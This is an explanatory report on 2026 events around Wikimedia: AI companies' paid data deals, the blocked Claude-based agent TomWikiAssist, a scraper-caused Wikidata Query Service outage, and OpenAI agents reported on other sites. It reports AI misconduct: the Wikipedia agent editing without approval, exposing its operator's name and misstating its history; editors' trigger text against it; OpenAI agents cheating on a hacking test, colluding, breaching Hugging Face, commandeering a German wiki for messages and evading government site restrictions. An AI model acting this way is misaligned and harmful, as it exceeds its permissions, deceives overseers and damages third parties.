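In January 2026, around Wikipedia's 25th birthday, the Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as Enterprise partners. Google was already a customer. OpenAI was not on the list, and it is unclear whether the company has signed a contract since.

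These companies could have copied the text for free, but they have to keep their chatbots current with the news. Editors change Wikipedia constantly, so a company that relies on crawling has to keep revisiting pages to find the changes.

A company may keep crawling after it signs a contract with Enterprise. Petrillo and Müller told the IETF in July 2025 that large companies don't always know what traffic they send, and that several teams in one company may collect the same data. This partly answers Smallbones's question in *The Signpost* about whether scrapers would eventually have enough, since one team may have everything it needs while another is just starting. A company that signs with Enterprise therefore has to find its own crawlers and move them over to the service.

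### Whether to charge

The Foundation justifies charging by arguing that heavy users should contribute according to their use. Donors give money to keep an encyclopedia free for readers, but without a paid service, some of that money goes towards delivering data to some of the world's richest companies. These companies add to the Foundation's work, and may also weaken its main source of income by answering questions themselves, which keeps readers away. The small hosting bill doesn't refute this argument, because it leaves out the lost readers.

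*Mining the commons*, a March 2026 essay in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, accepts that charging for heavy AI traffic can look like "overdue common sense". But it argues that the deals come "uncomfortably close to enclosure", the process by which early modern landowners fenced off land that villagers had shared. On this view, the Foundation risks turning something volunteers made for everyone into a supply for a few large firms.

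The comparison is weak for text because, unlike a villager shut out of a fenced field, anyone can still download all of Wikipedia's articles. The Foundation also gives community and research projects free Enterprise access on request. The comparison is stronger for images, which have no bulk download. Each time the Foundation tightens free access while selling faster access, critics have more reason to suspect that the limits are meant to increase sales as well as keep its sites stable.

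Petrillo and Müller acknowledge in their slides that putting Wikipedia behind a wall would go against the Foundation's mission. A reasonable test is whether someone with no money and a good reason can still get the data in a practical amount of time. A researcher can get the articles, but getting every photograph depends on the Foundation granting an exception.

### Did the load fall?

It is unclear whether the Foundation met its targets of 20% fewer scraper requests and 30% less bandwidth. Its 2026 statements do not suggest much relief. The March announcement said that automated requests were still causing an unsustainable load, and the draft plan for 2026–27, which was open for comment until the end of May, described "unprecedented increases in bot traffic". Traffic might have grown even faster without the limits, but there is no comparison to show by how much.

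The targets for 2026–27 put less weight on the amount of traffic. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026), a guide for *The Signpost*'s readers, lists a goal of halving the time that reliability engineers spend fighting scrapers, mainly by automating manual work. The Foundation also wanted enough spare capacity to serve popular images and videos without major incidents, and fewer commercial bots on its public servers. Without a published figure for the hours engineers were spending on scrapers, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the Foundation meets the first goal.

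## March 2026: an AI agent edits Wikipedia and is blocked

While the Foundation was introducing its new API limits in March 2026, volunteers on the English Wikipedia were dealing with an AI agent that wrote articles. The agent used Anthropic's language model Claude and edited through the account TomWikiAssist. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial technology company Covexent, ran it as a personal assistant. A single account like this puts almost no load on the servers, but someone still has to check what it writes.

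### What it wrote and how volunteers noticed

TomWikiAssist, a new account, began editing in the first week of March, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, a blog article based largely on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The account worked on topics related to AI safety and long-term forecasting. It created several articles, including ones on Long Bets, a website for public wagers on the future; Constitutional AI, a training method developed by Anthropic; and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check.

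Volunteers who review new articles thought the writing looked AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. One of them, SecretSpectre, left a standard warning on the account's talk page, where editors message each other. The agent replied that it was an AI and added a notice to its user page. It made this disclosure only after the warning, though The Wikipedian calls it voluntary. *Being Flagged* (2026), a post by tom-assistant on the agent's blog, concedes that the notice should have been there from the start.

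The same post defends the edits, claiming that the agent checked each citation against databases of published papers and that its mistakes were errors like wrong years and badly formatted references, not invented sources. There is little independent evidence for or against these claims. The Wikipedian judged that the Long Bets article could pass a casual review but not an expert one, and editors have since replaced it with a redirect.

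SecretSpectre alerted other editors, and Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unregistered bot, according to ForkLog. Jacobs had not sought the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots. The new articles also broke a November 2025 guideline, quoted by Willison, against using language models to write articles from scratch.

### The questions and the complaints

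Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page so they can appeal. Less than a week after the block, Lebleu went back to TomWikiAssist's page to ask what the account was for. The agent answered at length a day later and named its operator, which nobody had asked it to do.

Lebleu also asked whether Jacobs had told the agent to edit Wikipedia or the agent had decided to itself. *The Interrogation* (2026), a blog post by tom-assistant dated 12 March, says that Jacobs set a general direction, the agent chose the articles, and Jacobs didn't review the edits before they went live. According to the post, another editor, Gurkubondinn, asked for Jacobs's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts and then emailed the agent's account to ask whether Jacobs was reading.

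Editors had a good reason to ask who was responsible, since operators are accountable under the bot policy for any damage. But an operator can take responsibility through a Wikipedia account without giving a legal name, and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing other users' identities. Editors couldn't tell whether the name the agent gave was correct, and it was unclear who would be at fault if the agent had exposed the wrong person.

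Some editors also tried to stop the agent directly by posting text designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude. The Wikipedian reports that the agent went quiet after the first attempt but carried on after the second. The editor who had posted the text then found evidence in the agent's public code that its operator had changed it between the two attempts. That suggests the first attempt had some effect, although the blog post denies that the text affected the agent's replies. Even if the text did work, editors using this defence need to know which model an agent runs on, and an operator can evidently remove the weakness.

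The agent complained on its talk page. It cited Wikipedia's civility rules because an editor had called it a "clanker", an insulting word for a robot. It also described the attempts to shut it down as harassment, and the questions about Jacobs as an attack on a private individual. Because the block kept it from filing a formal complaint, it asked any uninvolved editor to file one for it. Administrators then removed its access to the talk page.

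English Wikipedia already prohibited generative AI in talk page discussions, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, the non-profit Wiki Education's review of what it learned in 2025. The agent's replies therefore broke another rule, even though an administrator had invited some of them.

*The Interrogation* calls the block "fair" but objects to the questions that followed. It does not mention the agent's complaint against the editors. The agent also posted about the dispute on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

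### How much the agent decided

Jacobs told the news site 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026). The posts are therefore poor evidence that the agent decided by itself to complain in public, although news headlines presented them as its angry response to its ban.

Gizmodo concludes that the bot was "performing personhood at the behest of its owner", which goes further than what Jacobs admitted. He wasn't sure that he had suggested the topic, and suggesting a topic is not the same as dictating the argument. His admission also concerns what the agent wrote about the episode afterwards, so we can't tell from it whether anyone prompted the complaint on the talk page.

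The agent's descriptions of its own work also need some caution. According to *Tom's Notes* (2026), the home page of its blog, by tom-assistant, every post spends at least 24 to 48 hours as a draft. But *Being Flagged*, dated 7 March, describes SecretSpectre's warning as arriving "today". Gizmodo quotes another passage in which the agent claims it had been editing "for weeks" before volunteers flagged it, but the account had started only that month.

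Jacobs does support one of the blog's main claims. He told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). So Jacobs probably decided to have the agent edit Wikipedia and let it pick the subjects. If the code changes were his, he also stepped in during the dispute. Either way, the bot policy made him responsible for the edits.

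Jacobs thought that Wikipedia was missing important material and that the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the ban an "overreaction". In an interview quoted in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), he said that people seemed "quite disoriented and terrified" by the agent. He has a point about the scale of the damage, which The Wikipedian also considered small compared with the argument about it. But the rule requires permission in advance, so editors couldn't be expected to wait for serious damage before enforcing it.

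### The guideline of 20 March

On 20 March, soon after the case, English Wikipedia's volunteers adopted a stricter guideline on text written by language models. Lebleu had proposed it with help from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that has been finding and removing AI-generated material since 2023. Editors supported it by 40 to 2, according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*. On Wikipedia, a guideline is slightly weaker than a policy and leaves more room for exceptions, though many news reports call this one a policy.

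Earlier proposals had failed because editors, though they agreed that something had to change, found each text too vague or too rigid, as Lebleu explained in Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026). By March there was more pressure to agree. A quotation in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* describes editors as "overwhelmed" by reports about AI-written text. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, by Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026), reports that Lebleu also saw "holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry".

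According to Beutler Ink, TomWikiAssist did not cause the change, though Lebleu did have agents in mind. In *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Lebleu told Adair (2026) that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and could do far more damage than a person using a chatbot.

The main difference from the November guideline is that the ban now covers existing articles as well as new ones:

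| Use of a language model | November 2025 | 20 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a new article from scratch | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Adding to or rewriting an existing article | Not covered | Forbidden |
| Suggesting basic copyedits to an editor's own text | Not covered | Allowed if a person reviews them and the model adds no content |
| Helping to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia | Not covered | Allowed |

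An editor who writes a paragraph about a bridge may ask a chatbot to correct the grammar and accept the corrections after checking them. But if the chatbot adds that the bridge opened in 1932, the editor can't keep the addition under this exception, even if the date is right. The guideline, as reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), also warns that a model may change a sentence's meaning so that the cited source no longer supports it.

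TomWikiAssist's articles would not have qualified for either exception, because the agent wrote the content itself and, by its own account, nobody reviewed it before publication. The agent claimed to have checked every citation, but the guideline forbids model-written text even when it is accurate.

The guideline's justification is that chatbot-generated text, even if some of it is good, often breaks Wikipedia's core rules, including the requirement that readers be able to verify what they read in reliable sources. Checking this takes time because a reviewer has to open each source and see whether it supports the sentence. Wiki Education's staff, who had spot-checked new editors' citations and tested the tools themselves, similarly concluded that editors should never paste a chatbot's output into an article.

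Hannah Clover, the 2024 Wikimedian of the Year, praised the new guideline as simple and clear in comments to Adair. David Lovett, another experienced editor, thought it wasn't strict enough. Enforcement may be the larger problem, since a rule doesn't help anyone recognise AI-written text. It mainly spares reviewers from arguing about a text's merits once they are confident that a model wrote it.

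The guideline also covers only the text of articles. Editors still have to rely on the bot policy and other rules to decide whether an agent may have an account or use Wikipedia's tools.

### Volunteers' rules and the Foundation's servers

The Foundation had no vote on the new guideline. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that it "does not determine editorial policies and guidelines on Wikipedia; volunteer editors do". The guideline applied only to the English Wikipedia, and the spokesperson said other language editions were still discussing how to handle AI.

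Volunteers can therefore block an agent's account, but a program blocked from editing can still read Wikipedia. The Foundation's engineers can limit its requests, though a rate limit doesn't stop a few bad edits a day. Volunteers could deal with TomWikiAssist on their own, as the engineers can with a crawler that never edits. An agent that edits pages and also sends many queries would concern both groups, and each might see only part of what it was doing.

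Volunteers also depend on the Foundation for much of their software. They can vote to require agents to identify themselves, but they might also need programmers to build a new way of detecting undeclared ones. The June issue of *The Signpost* (2026) reported that the Community Tech team, which built tools volunteers had requested, had been disbanded.

### Why this case was manageable

TomWikiAssist was fairly easy to deal with once volunteers had noticed it. All the known edits came from one account, so volunteers could review them together and stop the agent with one block. The agent admitted to being automated, so nobody had to prove it from the writing style. The bot policy already required approval, which Jacobs did not have. According to ForkLog, Lebleu said that editors had been lucky the agent was so open.

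Journalists could also reach Jacobs, who confirmed that the agent was his and explained why he had sent it to Wikipedia. By contrast, the Foundation itself attributed the agents' edits reported in October to OpenAI. Volunteers could block one account without Jacobs's cooperation, but being able to reach the owner would matter more if an agent kept returning under new names.

Editors had been worrying about harder cases since mid-February, in a discussion titled "AI agents are coming - what's the current state of protection?" The Wikipedian counted over 140 comments from more than 36 people. Some argued that the existing rule against "bot-like editing" was enough, whatever technology an account used. Others replied that an agent could work at a human pace and never look like a traditional bot. Sources disagree about TomWikiAssist's own speed. *The Interrogation* describes it as editing "at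 scale", while The Wikipedian describes its pace and volume as similar to a person's.

One participant said that editors would have to respond in much the same way to a real agent and to a person pretending to be one. This is true when they block an account for bad edits, but less so when they block it for running an unapproved bot, because they then need some reason to believe the account is automated, which TomWikiAssist itself gave them.

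On 19 March, a day before the new guideline, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It made AI-written changes to a range of articles, ignored warnings and, like some scrapers, used home internet connections. Unlike TomWikiAssist, it did not argue. It stopped editing, and administrators blocked it. Volunteers spotted it without an admission, but these two cases don't show how many other agents went unnoticed.

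AI contributions could also be labeled more consistently. The June issue of *The Signpost* covered research on a proposed tagging system for AI involvement. Tags could help reviewers decide what to check first, and TomWikiAssist's notice might have done the same if it had been there from the account's first edit. Tags would be less useful against an account like HermeneuticMind, whose operator would have little reason to add them.

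## May 2026: the outage of the Wikidata Query Service

On Thursday 7 May 2026, scrapers began to overload the Wikidata Query Service (WDQS), and the Foundation's engineers did not get it working properly again until the following Monday. As far as the engineers reported, the scrapers only sent queries, unlike the two agents that volunteers had noticed in March because of their edits.

According to the Foundation's incident report, as relayed by Novaknown, the outage lasted from 15:10 UTC on 7 May to 13:50 on 11 May, or 94 hours and 40 minutes. At its worst, half of all external requests timed out. Six servers were returning results from data more than 20 hours old. The report's title gives the date 13 May, two days after the outage ended.

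The engineers also discussed the problem publicly while working on it, in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026). "Eqiad" is their name for the core data centre in Virginia. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 7 May, 15:10 | The outage begins |
| Thursday, 17:00 | Update lag exceeds the Foundation's target throughout the Virginia data centre |
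| Friday 8 May, 09:45 | Engineers take the main query servers in Virginia out of use so that they can catch up with edits |
| Friday, 10:51 | The servers return to use, and the lag later starts to grow again |
| Later on Friday | Engineers limit the heaviest users' requests worldwide, but the outage continues through the weekend |
| Monday 11 May | Engineers find another scraper in the service's own logs and restrict it |
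| Monday, 13:50 | The outage ends |

When the engineers opened the task, the query servers in Dallas, the other core data centre, were still working normally.

The service remained available but was slow and unreliable. On Saturday evening, a user complained on Wikidata's *Report a technical problem/WDQS and Search* page that it "shouldn't take 65 seconds to fetch a list of cats" and also mentioned occasional error messages. Queries could also return out-of-date answers, which are harder to notice than errors. If an editor corrected a chemist's date of birth on Friday morning, a librarian's query that afternoon could still return the old date.

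### How reading held up writing

The query service keeps its copies of Wikidata in a database called Blazegraph. A program called the streaming updater carries each edit from the wiki to those copies, usually within seconds or minutes.

In May the scrapers' queries kept Blazegraph so busy that many other people's queries timed out. Blazegraph has a built-in token-bucket throttle, which is supposed to stop one heavy user from crowding out everyone else. Each client gets an allowance that refills at a steady rate. Once a client has used it up, the throttle rejects its requests with a "too many requests" error until the allowance refills.

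But the throttle limited the updater like any other client. Under the heavy load it began blocking updates too, so edits stopped reaching the copies and the update lag grew. The engineers don't explain how the updater used up its allowance. If the throttle limits the total time a client's requests can take, the updater would have reached its limit quickly, because each update would take longer on an overloaded database.

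The growing lag then triggered a safety rule on Wikidata. An engineer explains in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error* that when the lag stays above ten minutes, Wikidata slows down bots so that the query service has fewer changes to absorb. People can still edit by hand, because the developers don't want to waste editors' time by rejecting their edits. A bot built with Pywikibot, a common toolkit for Wikimedia bots, waits and tries again, and by default gives up after 15 attempts. In one log from an earlier period of lag, on 29 March, the bot gave up after about two and a half minutes.

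Scrapers that only read Wikidata stopped other programs from editing it. Their queries changed no data, so the rules about who may edit didn't apply to them. A volunteer's bot that adds library records to Wikidata could fail for hours because a stranger's scraper was sending demanding queries to the query service.

The safety rule makes sense when heavy editing causes the lag. In May, updates piled up because the database was not accepting them, so the rule could only slow the backlog's growth.

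The rule also limits only the tools that follow it. The developer of QuickStatements 3.0, which volunteers use to make large batches of edits, said in the same discussion that the tool uses an API without this check. In January, users had complained that their batches were stalling because the servers sometimes set waiting times of up to six hours. The developer changed the tool to use its own, shorter waiting times. A volunteer whose bots followed the lag rule said that other editors kept asking for a fix, though the bots were doing what the policy required.

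Bot owners therefore saw the May outage as a problem with editing. One reported, apparently on Friday 8 May, that the lag figure bots receive had reached about 40 minutes. Some suspected the editing tool QuickStatements, because a volunteer had just begun using it to import a large set of library data. But the lag kept rising later that day while the tool was making few edits, and one volunteer concluded that QuickStatements was probably not the cause.

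The messages also suggest that queries caused the lag. The lag figure fell from 51 minutes to its normal level of about five seconds at around 10:00 UTC, 15 minutes after the engineers had taken the Virginia servers out of use. It began to climb again shortly after 11:00, once the servers were back and people could query them. However, the figure may have fallen simply because it left out servers that were not in use.

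The 51 minutes are not directly comparable with the 20 hours in the incident report. Bots pause by default when their figure passes five seconds, but the engineer put the threshold at ten minutes of lag, so the two scales must differ.

### Why one scraper stayed hidden until Monday

To find and limit the heaviest users on Friday, the engineers relied on a sample of one in every 128 requests to all of Wikimedia's sites, which helped them identify several scrapers. On Monday they searched the query service's own logs, which record all of its traffic, and found another scraper that the sample had not shown. Once they had restricted it, timeouts returned to their usual level.

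A small sample is useful for finding a program that makes a huge number of requests, but much less useful for finding one that makes fewer, harder requests. Suppose a scraper sends 300,000 queries over the 94.7 hours of the outage, or about 3,170 an hour. Each hour, about 25 of them would end up in the sample, along with some 3.7 million other requests. This assumes that Wikimedia normally receives around 130,000 requests a second, an estimate based on its figures for the papal election.

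If each of the scraper's queries took 60 seconds to finish or time out, a rate of 0.88 queries a second would mean about 53 were running at any moment. If each took half a second, fewer than one would be running on average, though the number of requests would be the same.

By comparison, a crawler fetching ordinary web pages at 20 a second, the limit in the robot policy, would add about 560 requests an hour to the sample. It would appear there over 20 times as often, even though it sent no queries to the query database.

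Whether 53 long queries would overload the service depends on how many servers share them and on the content of each query. The numbers are invented, and the real scraper may have behaved quite differently. But they show how a program could be barely noticeable in Wikimedia's overall traffic and still seriously burden one of its services.

According to Novaknown, the engineers later lifted their Friday limits, which, like the emergency blocks in January, had caught some legitimate users.

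One engineer had written a simple change that would let the updater bypass the throttle, but did not want to install it just before the weekend without having thought through its side effects. The change would probably have kept the data fresher and the bots running, but it would not have stopped the timeouts and would have given an overloaded database more work. Waiting was defensible, though it meant the updater remained subject to the throttle for the rest of the outage.

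### Earlier trouble with the service

Engineers had known about the problem with the throttle for almost nine years. Wikimedia Phabricator (2017) records that on 8 August 2017 the throttle cut off the updater on one server, and the updater stopped delivering edits altogether. The engineer who reported this thought it would be better to make the updater cope with the throttle than to make the updater a special case. A colleague replied that "updates should definitely be excluded". They marked the task as done the same day. The updater in the 2026 outage has a different name and appears to be a newer program, so whatever they changed in 2017 may not have carried over.

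It had also long been hard to see who was using the service. After three incidents in about three weeks, apparently in late 2022, an engineer asked on Wikimedia Phabricator for a tool or instructions to help identify the most common user agents. The team had ended the worst incident by finding and banning one abusive user agent, and wanted to be able to do that again.

An incident on 10 November 2025 resembled the May outage even more closely. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) describes two spikes in lag, one of about 20 minutes in Dallas only and one of over two hours in both data centres. The usual tools showed no obviously abusive traffic, so two engineers began searching the raw logs. They banned one client with a very generic label that seemed to send only malformed queries. The spikes were over by then, so they couldn't tell whether the ban had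 made any difference.

That experience could have prompted the engineers to check the logs sooner in May. In November they had planned to repair the dashboard that displays the logs, so that they would be "in better shape next time". After the May outage, they were still planning to add instructions for finding troublesome traffic directly in the logs.

Months before the scraper attacks of January 2026, someone pointed out on Wikimedia Phabricator that the query service's rate limits seemed to exist only inside Blazegraph, and asked whether they could move to the edge of the network. The answer was "probably not". A limit inside the database takes effect only after a request has arrived, and the same limit also applied to the updater. In May, the engineers concluded that the limits belonged in a separate gateway in front of the service.

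By April the service was having problems again. The lag had become abnormal on 25 March, almost exactly when the Foundation switched its main operations from Dallas to Virginia. A volunteer asked whether the switch was the cause, but nobody in the discussion answered. From 2 April, several clients simultaneously put the service under heavy load for about five days. The automatic defences were not enough, so engineers had to intervene.

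Rapid editing may have added to the trouble in April. One participant noted that a single account had made 203,000 edits in one day, an average of 141 a minute, and argued that editing so fast while the lag was high broke the bot policy. The account's owner had been using QuickStatements to import records from a German library catalogue and had assumed that the tool respected the lag rule. The import was ordinary volunteer work, but it gave the updater more edits to deliver while the database was already busy.

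The Wikidata platform team later said that incidents serious enough to affect the service's reliability targets happened about once a week. The May outage was therefore unusual mainly for its length.

### An abandoned database

Blazegraph is open-source software that its original developers no longer maintain. Bluerasberry (2026) writes in *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* that Amazon hired the whole team soon after Wikidata had committed to the database, and that Blazegraph has had no major update since 2015. Wikidata's *New Database Backend for WDQS* dates the end of maintenance to 2018. Either way, the Foundation had been running the service on unmaintained software for years by the time of the outage.

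Blazegraph had not been the Foundation's first choice. Legoktm, a former member of one of its engineering teams, recalled in the discussion under Bluerasberry's article that staff had first considered a system of their own. They then picked a database called Titan, but another company hired its developers roughly the week the Foundation was making its final decision. Blazegraph's developers were later hired away too, but staff decided to go ahead with it rather than start again. Legoktm was not sure that this was the wrong decision at the time.

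Bawolff, another commenter, thought the Foundation should have taken over Blazegraph. Its public code suggested that only about two people had done most of the work, and Bawolff thought the Foundation could have hired replacements. Legoktm pointed out that the Foundation did assign two people at first, before a reorganisation moved the project to another department. Bawolff recalled that those two mostly kept the service running and did little to develop the database.

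Meanwhile, the data kept growing. Blazegraph stores facts as triples, three-part statements such as "Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw". Wikidata's *SPARQL query service/WDQS graph split* gives a total of over 16 billion triples, growing by about a billion a year. At that size, rebuilding the database from a fresh copy of Wikidata took one to two months, or longer if the process crashed and had to start again. The Foundation warned in a blog post, quoted in *Getting and hosting your own copy of Wikidata*, that reaching Blazegraph's size limit "poses the greatest risk for catastrophic failure", because the service could then take no more updates.

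The engineer's caution before the weekend seems more reasonable given how long such rebuilds can take. According to Novaknown, repairing one earlier corruption of the data took about 60 days. A faulty change to how updates reach the database could have done far more harm than a few days of stale answers.

As a stopgap, the Foundation split the data. On 20 January 2026 it finished moving information about scholarly articles, around a third of Wikidata's items, into a separate database with its own query address. Bluerasberry, who discloses working on a tool that relies on this information, says that combining the two databases in one query is too difficult in practice. The split was supposed to gain about two years. It reduced the amount of data in the main database but not the number of queries, and about a week later scrapers brought the service down.

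### Moving to QLever

The long-term fix is to replace Blazegraph, the service's database. The Foundation narrowed the choice to Virtuoso and QLever, and in the spring of 2026 its Wikidata platform team proposed QLever, from the University of Freiburg. In tests between October and March, QLever loaded all of Wikidata and matched or beat Blazegraph on every measure the team had set.

Patel-Schneider's independent study, *Benchmarking SPARQL Engines on Wikidata Queries*, compared four databases that support SPARQL, the language used to query Wikidata. QLever was the fastest, and Blazegraph was significantly slower than some of the others. Bluerasberry says both finalists have 10 to 100 times Blazegraph's capacity.

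Bawolff doubted that figure because theoretical capacity is easy to claim before anyone tests it. The benchmark did not seem to cover many people sending queries at once, or a database that changed as people edited Wikidata. After reading about QLever's design, Bawolff suspected that rapid changes might slow it more than they slow Blazegraph. On a closer look at the benchmark, the results seemed more promising, but the setup still seemed artificial.

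These gaps matter because in May the service had to handle many queries and a stream of updates at the same time, and failed at both. The Foundation's own tests partly fill them. The team ran repeated rounds of updates and replayed some real traffic, though it describes the set of queries as limited. A fast database should also finish many heavy queries sooner, so fewer would run at once. In the earlier example, cutting each query from 60 seconds to six would reduce the number running at any moment from 53 to about five.

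The Foundation also risks repeating its experience with Blazegraph. Bawolff counted about five reasonably active contributors to QLever and described it as essentially one professor's project with help from students. The platform team plans to separate the database from the rest of the service so that the database would be easier to replace again. That would limit the damage if QLever's developers left, but someone would still have to maintain QLever until it was replaced.

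Bluerasberry expected the migration to be complete by summer 2027. Many users will have to change their queries, because Wikidata's current system uses its own older variant of SPARQL. Scholia, the tool Bluerasberry works on, needed changes to about 400 queries. In August 2026 a task on Wikimedia Phabricator still listed the move away from Blazegraph as under way.

John Broughton, also commenting on the article, argued that the Foundation could have afforded to act before there was a crisis, since it and its separate endowment had at least $300 million between them. That money could not have bought a quick fix in May, however. Extra servers would share the queries, but each would need its own copy of the data and would have to process every edit.

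### How much was traffic and how much was design

The engineers attributed the outage to "aggressive scrapers", and there is good evidence for this. Timeouts returned to normal after the engineers restricted the last scraper. The service had worked on many days with the same database and throttle, so the design alone cannot explain the failure on 7 May.

But the design made the consequences worse. When the engineers opened their task, an early round of limits had reduced the number of timeouts, but the update lag in Virginia kept growing. If the queries alone had been delaying the updates, the lag should have begun to level off as the load eased. The throttle on the updater is a likely reason it didn't, and the growing lag kept the safety rule active and the bots waiting.

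Exempting the updater would not have prevented all of the lag. In April the platform team had explained that heavy reading alone can make updates fall behind, because the database cannot write fast enough while answering so many queries. The outage would probably still have happened with a better throttle, but with fresher data and less disruption to editing.

The outage lasted as long as it did mostly because of poor monitoring. The engineers found the hidden scraper the day they searched the full logs, and the outage ended that day. If they had searched them on Friday, it might have lasted about one day instead of four. A redesign document from the same month, cited by Novaknown, describes the service as operationally fragile and hard to observe, and the outage supports both criticisms.

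The scrapers' operators are still at fault for using a free public service so heavily that other people could not use it. But a sturdier service could have handled the same traffic with much less harm. Fixing the throttle would also not remove every cause of lag. Bot owners again reported lag high enough to stop their programs on July 15 and 28, though they did not know why.

The engineers named no company in May. They restricted the last scraper by its "signatures", meaning recognisable features of its requests, which can work even when nobody knows who runs the scraper. The Foundation first suggested a possible link to OpenAI's agents in October, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). OpenAI has so far found no confirmation of a link, according to RIA Novosti's *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов со сбоем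 в Wikimedia* (2026).

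## July to September 2026: OpenAI agents are found on other websites

In May the Foundation's engineers stopped the last scraper without naming its operator. Over the next few months, OpenAI and outside researchers reported that the company's agents had broken into one platform, filled an old wiki with messages and tried to get past restrictions on government websites. Anyone running a large public site now had a reason to check old logs. Wikimedia had more reason than most, because strangers can edit its wikis, as they could the old wiki, and it has the kind of data the agents were looking for. In *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, Zahn reports OpenAI's explanation that its research agents tend to seek out authoritative public sources.

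Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes a volunteer group called Swarmchasers that also searched for the agents, using odd names and phrases they reused. As of September, the group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these finds were only a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company.

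### Hugging Face, July

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had detected an intrusion. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents, which they linked to Hugging Face the next day.

The agents were taking an internal test of hacking skills, and many were looking for a way to cheat. Redwood Research, which reviewed the incident with the non-profit METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026).

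The most serious harm established in these cases was at Hugging Face. The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some of the company's source code. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it released.

### The German wiki, May and June

On 4 September the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. The message board was DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language programming wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. Agents made their first successful edit there on 24 May and initially posted mostly lists of useful links. On 16 June their activity jumped, and they began to message each other directly and share answers.

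*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki. The researchers counted about 18,000 posts in all. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups.

The known harm is that the agents took over a volunteer site and left its moderator to clean up. They used the wiki to leave notes for each other, unlike TomWikiAssist, which had written articles for people to read, so an editor could not have improved their pages by checking the sources.

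Within days, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) named more sites that researchers said the agents had reached, including a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, which agents edited nearly 30 times, and an FBI site that publishes crime statistics. The researchers said the agents had got round the FBI site's restrictions on bots but had not broken into a private database.

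### Government sites and public data

On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had hacked a government website in June. The agent had accessed public and non-public data, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*. OpenAI had found the activity in August through its own review.

The same day, the AI evaluation group Transluce published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), which describes three failed attempts to break into sites that publish data. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added more cases. Between the two reports, OpenAI said that it was reviewing several incidents on US government sites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of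 latest models*).

The table combines these accounts. The date of the Medicare incident comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026).

| Site | Date in 2026 | What agents did | Harm established |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | Tried to break in | None found |
| Data USA, a public statistics site | 28 May | Tried to break in | None found |
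| US Department of Education | 17 June | Made over 200,000 requests, including a crude attempt to break in | The department found no impact |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Got past access restrictions | Access to non-public data, but not to individual medical records |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Tried to break in | None found |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | Summer | Reposted public information elsewhere | No access to non-public information, according to the agency |

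The harm to these sites was mostly slight, though Cable and colleagues warn that their public records are incomplete and cannot rule out successful attempts. OpenAI had not confirmed the attempted break-in at the Department of Education.

On 1 October, the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security reported a longer list, naming 55 websites from which agents had taken data, most of it public, between March and 20 September. Smalley (2026) reported in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that nobody outside Asymmetric Security had confirmed the findings. OpenAI replied that much of the activity involved "routine research tasks" using public information. The researchers' lists overlap, so adding their totals would count some sites more than once.

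Cable and colleagues traced this kind of activity back to at least 6 March, with weaker signs from November 2025, so agents were already looking up public data when the Wikidata Query Service failed on 7 May. Some of them may have been querying Wikidata that week, but the dates don't show that they were.

### What the agents were trying to do

Outside the hacking test, most of the agents seem to have been answering research questions. The tasks on DseWiki usually came in a series of five questions. In one example, the agents had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then a break of about 43 minutes. During the break they could search the web but did not yet know the next question. That gave them a reason to collect information on anything that might come up, and to ask other agents what the next question would be.

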